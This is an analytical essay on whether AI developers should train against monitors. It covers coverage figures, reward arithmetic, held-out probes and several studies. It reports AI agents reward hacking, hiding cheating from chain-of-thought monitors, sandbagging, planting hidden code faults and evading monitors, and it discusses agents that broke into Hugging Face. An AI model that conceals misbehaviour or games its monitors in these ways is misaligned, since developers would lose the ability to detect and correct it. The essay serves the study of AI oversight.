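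*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports an estimate that 99.2% of the internal traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that staff ran through the company's general programming interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. This second estimate covered only AI models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

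The overall detection rate is the share of sessions monitored multiplied by the detection rate within them. If a combination of monitors catches 97% of the bad runs in the sessions it covers, it will catch 73% of all bad runs at 75% coverage and 91% at 94% coverage. This assumes that bad runs are equally common in covered and uncovered sessions, but the July agents were in an evaluation that the monitors didn't cover. At 75% coverage, extending the same monitors to every session would catch 24 more of every 100 bad runs, while adding a perfect monitor to the sessions already covered would catch only two more.

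The coverage figures may be out of date, because OpenAI was changing the system during the exercise and Rein and Kaufman didn't evaluate the changes. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Cross notes that Rein and Kaufman haven't verified the fixes.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and regularly test six claims about monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own internal AI models, so a monitor may have the same faults as the agent it is checking. If a monitor deliberately withheld what it found, lowering its alarm threshold wouldn't help.

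## What happens when training rewards passing the monitors

A monitor's detection rate is useful only while the AI model doesn't adapt to the monitor. The model can adapt most directly during training, if the developer lowers its reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm. Developers have an obvious reason to try this, because a monitor that recognises cheating seems ideal for training a model not to cheat, and using it only to count the cheating seems wasteful.

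*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that collects the arguments for and against, quotes a rule from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Under his rule, a developer may train an AI model on its final output, but never on how the model reached that output or on the findings of any tool that analyses this process. He argues that these tools reveal misbehaviour and that training on their findings would teach the model to defeat them.

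People who hold the conditional position allow more than this. In the essay's version, a developer can train on some monitors but should save others for evaluation, because a monitor reveals little about a model trained to pass it. Bronson Schoen, a researcher quoted in the essay, considers the held-out monitor the core of the argument. If developers train on a model's behaviour, researchers can still check its reasoning, and if developers train on the reasoning, researchers can check the activations. But if developers train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, researchers have nothing left to check that would show whether the model became honest or only learned to hide.

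Neel Nanda replies that the choice is less stark. All training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on activations. If training spoils one probe, another type of probe might still work. Nanda and Schoen agree that experiments have to settle this, and differ mainly about what to do in the meantime. Schoen expects companies to treat a useful technique as safe until somebody proves it unsafe.

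### Stop cheating or hide it

When training penalizes an agent for triggering alarms, the agent can increase its reward either by stopping its cheating or by hiding it better. Training reinforces whichever behavior got the most reward among those the agent tried.

Suppose the coding agent earns 1 point when its tests appear to pass. If it works honestly, they pass 60% of the time. If it cheats, they always appear to pass, though hiding the cheating is awkward and spoils one attempt in ten. Each alarm costs the agent 1 point. Its average rewards are then:

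| What the agent does | No monitor | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats openly | 1.0 | 0.2 (alarm 80% of the time) | 0.1 (alarm 90% of the time) |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.9 | 0.8 (alarm 10% of the time) | 0.5 (alarm 40% of the time) |

Hidden cheating earns the most reward under one monitor, but adding a second makes honest work the most rewarded option, even though the pair still misses 60% of hidden cheating. With only one monitor, an agent that happens never to have tried hiding its cheating will still move from open cheating to honest work, because honest work earns 0.6 and open cheating earns 0.2. It may then keep working honestly without ever discovering hidden cheating.

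More generally, let g be the extra reward from hidden cheating over honest work (0.3 here), c the detection rate for hidden cheating, and f the false-alarm rate on honest work. Honest work pays better when the penalty P satisfies

P > g / (c − f)

With a single monitor that catches 10% of hidden cheating and never raises a false alarm, the penalty must exceed 3 points. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest sessions, the penalty must exceed 6 points. If hidden cheating sets off no more alarms than honest work, no penalty is large enough.

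*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that face random audits. More auditing deters some misconduct, but agents that continue anyway put more effort into concealment, so the share of them that the auditor catches can fall. If an agent can gain more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, neither heavier penalties nor more audits will deter every agent. The developer then has to get better evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce the gain from cheating.

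Gans and Holden apply this to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with each other had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents got no reward for stopping, and the worst punishment they expected was to lose credit for a task they couldn't do anyway. In terms of the table, the reward for honest work was 0. A developer could change that by giving an agent some credit for reporting that it can't do the task.

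Training against probes has led to honesty in some experiments and concealment in others, and results differ by type of probe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises tests by the research organisation FAR.AI in which AI models lied more than 85% of the time after training with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version during training also favoured honesty. These results fit the arithmetic, though the thresholds may not apply outside these experiments.

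The essay also quotes a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that predicts when training pressure on a model's reasoning will make that reasoning harder to monitor. They split the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict if the model can only earn the output reward by using reasoning that the other part penalises. For example, there is a conflict if an agent is rewarded for passing tests by any means but penalised for thinking about cheating. Rewarding it for reasoning in plain English probably doesn't create a conflict. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor, but it was also difficult to train models to optimise such rewards.

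### When OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning

The best-known experiment of this kind is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI gave an AI model partly written programs and told it to make all the tests pass. The model often cheated, and its chain of thought often showed this openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model, GPT-4o, checked the work and caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions.

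OpenAI then lowered the agent's reward whenever a reasoning monitor flagged it. The agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But the penalty also taught it to conceal cheating, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Concealment also weakens the evidence that honest agents are honest, because the penalty has begun to shape the reasoning by its effect on the monitor. Suppose that before the penalty, the reasoning mentions cheating in 80% of dishonest sessions and 1% of honest ones. Clean reasoning then appears in 20% of dishonest sessions and 99% of honest ones, so it is about five times as common when the agent is honest. If the penalty reduces the mentions to 5% of dishonest sessions, clean reasoning appears in 95% of those and 99% of honest ones, and a developer who sees it learns almost nothing about whether the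 agent is honest.

The monitor in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning. OpenAI withheld the agent's actions, which still showed the cheating, to study pressure on reasoning in isolation. Josh Levy, a commenter cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that this made concealment the easiest route. If the agent had also needed to hide its cheating in its actions, it might have found it simpler to do the work. The result is therefore good evidence against training on one narrow monitor, but weak evidence about training on several. It also slightly supports the conditional position, because OpenAI needed another way to identify cheating to count what the monitor missed.

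According to the same essay, Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant hidden faults in code without setting off an alarm. When training used only an output monitor or only a reasoning monitor, the model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often. When training used both, the model couldn't use its reasoning this way without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and failing to find a way past both monitors in training doesn't prove that none exists.

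### Training on answers alone

After the 2025 experiment, OpenAI advised developers to reward only a model's outputs, not its chain of thought. Every monitor that reads the reasoning would then be held out of training. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that reasoning can come to look safer than it is even if no reward depends on it.

Training a model to write safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, for two reasons. First, the same network writes both, so the habit can spread from the answers to the reasoning. Second, the answer follows from the reasoning, so a model that reasons in a safe-looking way is more likely to give a safe-looking answer and earn the reward. Training then reinforces everything that came before the reward, including the reasoning.

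Each route suggests a remedy. Using one network to reason and another to answer would stop the habit from spreading. Applying the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's words would stop training from reinforcing the reasoning along with the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that its mitigations for these two problems gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. In one of its test settings, training on outputs had removed the unwanted behaviour entirely, so the change in reasoning there wasn't concealment.

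A monitor can therefore stay out of training and still lose some of its value. FAR.AI's Deception Team thinks probes are less exposed to this problem, and gives two reasons in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). An AI model depends on its internal representations to do its work, so it can't easily replace them late in training, and ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on text. If this is right, a developer who can keep only one monitor out of training should probably choose a probe. The team builds such tools, and much of the evidence comes from its own experiments, so other groups' results will matter.

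### Has large-scale training hidden anything yet?

These experiments show what training can do to reasoning, but some were designed to produce that effect, and companies' ordinary training might affect reasoning much less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured the effect of ordinary training with 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In some evaluations, researchers changed one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could detect from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer.

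OpenAI's score is called g-mean², and in its basic form it is

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of cases with 10% false alarms scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags half of everything at random scores 0.25. OpenAI tracked this score through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, and it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale didn't materially reduce monitorability, but added that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might be different. The tests could probably have detected at least a crude loss of monitorability, since *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that reports them, found that they could identify simple AI models trained to hide their reasoning.

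One test, for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), did seem to show a decline when its score fell late in one of the runs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this to noise. By then the model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so most of the apparent cases were ordinary mistakes, which contained no evidence of sandbagging for a monitor to find. They now use part of the data to decide which questions show a real effect and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600 of that run, fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, which is too few to report a score. This works on the same principle as a held-out monitor, because chance results that help to select a question no longer count towards its score.

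A second piece of evidence came from a mistake at OpenAI. Some of the AI models it used to grade work during reinforcement learning could read the reasoning of the models they were grading, so the grades may have unintentionally rewarded or punished that reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small. Letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the rewards they gave, and monitorability scores stayed about the same through the affected stages. When OpenAI retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, its monitorability score didn't change. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

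OpenAI shared a draft with outsiders, including Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accidental grading. The other 20% was concern about effects that would be too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

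The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training sessions. The review considers what would happen if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those sessions and the grader marked it down each time. This would affect 15 of every million training sessions. (The review says 150, which would be right if the model mentioned it in 1% of the graded sessions.) If training covered ten trillion tokens (words and word fragments), as the review guesses it might have, the affected sessions would contain about 150 million tokens. That could be enough to teach the model not to mention wanting power, without changing anything OpenAI measured.

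The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed something of this kind. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but it would no longer provide early evidence about the model's goals. OpenAI ran several experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning, and found no large changes. All but one put more samples under pressure than the training of any affected model had, but the experiments measured other properties of the reasoning. The reviewer also said that the conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI, which made several claims without sharing the evidence.

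Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one such error, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. So a developer can decide to keep a monitor's evidence out of training and still fail. OpenAI now has an automatic system that scans for such errors.

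The reassuring results from December 2025 may already be out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its reasoning, puts less incriminating information in it, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI had earlier found that AI models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and called this good news. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to the change, but other factors may have too. In November, OpenAI reported that training on text written by other AI models can also increase this control, so a model could learn concealment from that text even if its own training never rewarded it.

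### A monitor that training never touched

Few experiments have tested the conditional position directly. An ideal one would train an AI agent against several kinds of monitor, such as output, behaviour and reasoning monitors, and measure how many of the remaining fakes were caught by a kind held out of training, such as a probe. No published study seems to have done this with these monitors or in any similar arrangement.

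A calculation shows what such a study might find. Take two monitors, each with a d′ of 3, one used in training and one held out. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the held-out monitor catches 75% of ordinary fakes. Suppose training selects fakes that get the same score from the training monitor as the average honest session. If the scores are bell-shaped and the two monitors' scores have a correlation of ρ among fakes, the selected fakes average 3 × (1 − ρ) on the held-out monitor, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

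| Correlation among fakes | Selected fakes that the held-out monitor catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 1% |

Jha found a correlation of about 0.58 among competent output monitors. At that correlation, the held-out monitor would catch only about 10%, so holding out one of several similar monitors would achieve little. This calculation assumes that training selects among the kinds of fake the agent already produces. If the agent instead learned to exploit a weakness specific to the first monitor, the held-out monitor's catch rate would fall less.

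The closest real test is in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Davies, 2026). Davies developed simulated attackers using only stand-in monitors, then tested them against a held-out monitor that OpenAI had formerly used. Between 0.5% and 23% of the attacks got past it, depending on the method and how far Davies had optimised it. A developer who had used only the weakest attacks would therefore have reported a detection rate of 99.5%. Pessimists can point out that evasion carried over to a monitor the attackers had never faced, and conditionalists that this monitor still caught at least 77% of the attacks. It was probably quite similar to the stand-ins, so a monitor of another kind might have done better. Davies also warns that artificial attacks can contain traces of their origin that real misbehaviour would lack.

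*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* explains what a developer would need to learn from tests like these. It divides the AI models that training might produce into honest ones, schemers that the monitor catches, and schemers that it misses. Suppose their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training eliminates only the schemers that the monitor catches, the other two groups grow in proportion, and the chance of ending up with an undetected schemer rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%.

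Training might also favour honest models over undetected schemers. Let R be the factor by which it multiplies the odds between them, which start at 6 to 1. The chance of an undetected schemer falls only if

R > 1 + (share of schemers the monitor catches / share of honest models)

Here R has to exceed 1 + 30/60, or 1.5. If the monitor caught schemers in 60% of cases and 30% of the models were honest, R would have to exceed 3. So the more scheming a monitor finds across training runs, the riskier it is to train against that monitor, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. To estimate R, a developer could train against some monitors and test with others. One commenter said that researchers don't yet have enough uncorrelated monitors to do that.

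### Forty years of cuckoo finch eggs

Cuckoo finches and their hosts, tawny-flanked prinias, show how a long contest can go when the host has no held-out monitors. In a study later than the one on three hosts, Spottiswoode and Stevens compared eggs that both species laid in one area of Zambia over about forty years, using measurements based on bird vision.

The eggs of both species became more varied in colour during that time, as biologists would expect if eggs of a rare colour are harder to match. But the parasitic cuckoo finch kept up. Its eggs were closer in colour to prinia eggs from the same period than to those from other periods.

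The hosts' changes helped for a time but didn't end the contest, and prinias still reject only about half of real cuckoo finch eggs. They would presumably reject fewer if they stopped changing. The parasite adapts to whatever its host does, as pessimists say, but forty years of adaptation didn't make the host's checks useless.

An AI developer's position differs from a prinia's in two ways. First, a prinia changes what a genuine egg looks like and compares eggs with its own, so its standard is always up to date. A developer can do the same with an unpredictable code for each test run, but can't keep changing what honest reasoning looks like. Second, prinias and cuckoo finches both need a breeding season to produce a new generation, while training can alter an AI model in days and a new monitor may take weeks to build and test.

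### Secret and changing monitors

A developer with too few monitors to hold some out of training might keep them secret or rotate them instead. Secrecy alone doesn't prevent a model from adapting to the monitors, because training makes behavior that lowers the reward less common even if the model doesn't know why the reward fell. Cuckoo finches similarly evolved eggs that resemble prinia eggs without knowing which features prinias check.

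Rotation has the same weakness if the verdicts still affect the reward. Suppose a developer has ten monitors and picks one at random to judge each session. Cheating that passes nine of them but always fails the tenth loses its reward only 10% of the time, so training discourages it less than if the tenth monitor judged every session. But over many sessions, training still favours cheating that passes all ten, so the developer has in effect trained on the whole set, only more slowly.

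Secrecy matters more if the AI model can reason about its monitors. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that models with knowledge of their monitoring learned to cheat undetected earlier and more often than models without it. They suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of training data. That would be difficult because companies and researchers publish a lot about how monitoring works, and future models may be trained on it.

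In Gans and Holden's model, random audits can fail if an agent can learn when they will happen. If a violation gains an agent 10 points, evidence survives concealment half the time, and the penalty is 2,000 points, auditing 1% of sessions is enough, because the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 10. But an agent that can find out beforehand whether it faces an audit will misbehave when it doesn't. Raising the penalty then no longer lets the developer audit less, because it also gives the agent more reason to find out. Gans and Holden note that the July agents spent much of their effort learning how the scoring worked. The agents expected a check on whether they had cheated and looked for ways to defeat it, though OpenAI's grader didn't make that check. A monitor that is secret, or that doesn't even exist, can therefore lead an agent to conceal more.

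Changing a monitor is more promising when the changes are based on what it missed. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) trained an AI model to disguise records of scheming, then retrained a monitor on the disguised records it had missed. The new monitor was substantially harder to fool, including for several other AI models not used in its training, and it was somewhat better at detecting ordinary scheming. But those other models were only instructed to disguise the records, and a model trained against the new monitor might learn to fool it.

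Developers can also improvise follow-up questions after a model finishes a task. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, researchers asked models questions such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", then read the new reasoning. Monitorability improved, mostly because of what the models wrote in their reasoning rather than confessions in their answers. A developer can think of a new question much faster than it can build a new kind of monitor, and can keep the answers out of training.

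### Keeping the AI models that raise the fewest alarms

Even if no verdict ever affects a reward, developers still decide which AI models to release, and they naturally prefer models that raise few alarms. This is much weaker than training against a monitor, as an example by Matt MacDermott, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells, makes clear. Suppose 90% of the ways to train an AI model produce a misaligned one, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If training can easily learn to pass the test, penalising failure leaves the chance of an aligned model at about 10%. But if the developer trains models without using the test and discards those that fail, the chance rises to

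(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned pass the test. The developer is now far more likely to have an aligned model, but the chance of having a misaligned model that passes the test has also risen, from 9% to 50%. Repeating the test may not help, since the same models may pass again. A held-out test that was equally accurate, with errors independent of the first test's, would raise the chance of having an aligned model to 90%.

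Selection is weaker partly because it involves few choices. Picking the best of 16 models provides four yes-or-no answers' worth of information (2⁴ = 16), while a penalty applied in a million training sessions can provide a million. But the effects of selection accumulate if each new model learns from the outputs of the last, as happened with the copied models in Eicher's simulation. Staff can also apply selection pressure without realising it, for example by trying different training methods until the alarms stop, and a monitor they consult each time is no longer really held out.

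Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. It also plans to report monitorability results with each new frontier reasoning model for as long as its safety strategy depends on them, so that outsiders can see any decline. OpenAI's October account of its monitoring treats avoiding incentives for evasion as a separate problem from detection. These commitments deal mainly with training. A model like Astra must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. This is a sensible precaution, but it also selects for models that pass the evaluation.

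A fall in alarms can mean that a model misbehaves less or that monitors catch less of its misbehaviour. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors still caught 80% of cases, or that it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40%. OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned, which other evaluations support, and says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information, so flags that depend on reasoning can't show which explanation is correct.

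*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's results, criticizes the company for having no promising backup if the model's reasoning stopped being informative, and for not using other methods that look inside the model. By the end of October, OpenAI had made activation probes, one such method, the first layer of its internal monitoring. If it kept some probes out of both training and release decisions, it could use them to check whether Astra misbehaves less than Sol or only hides its misbehavior better.
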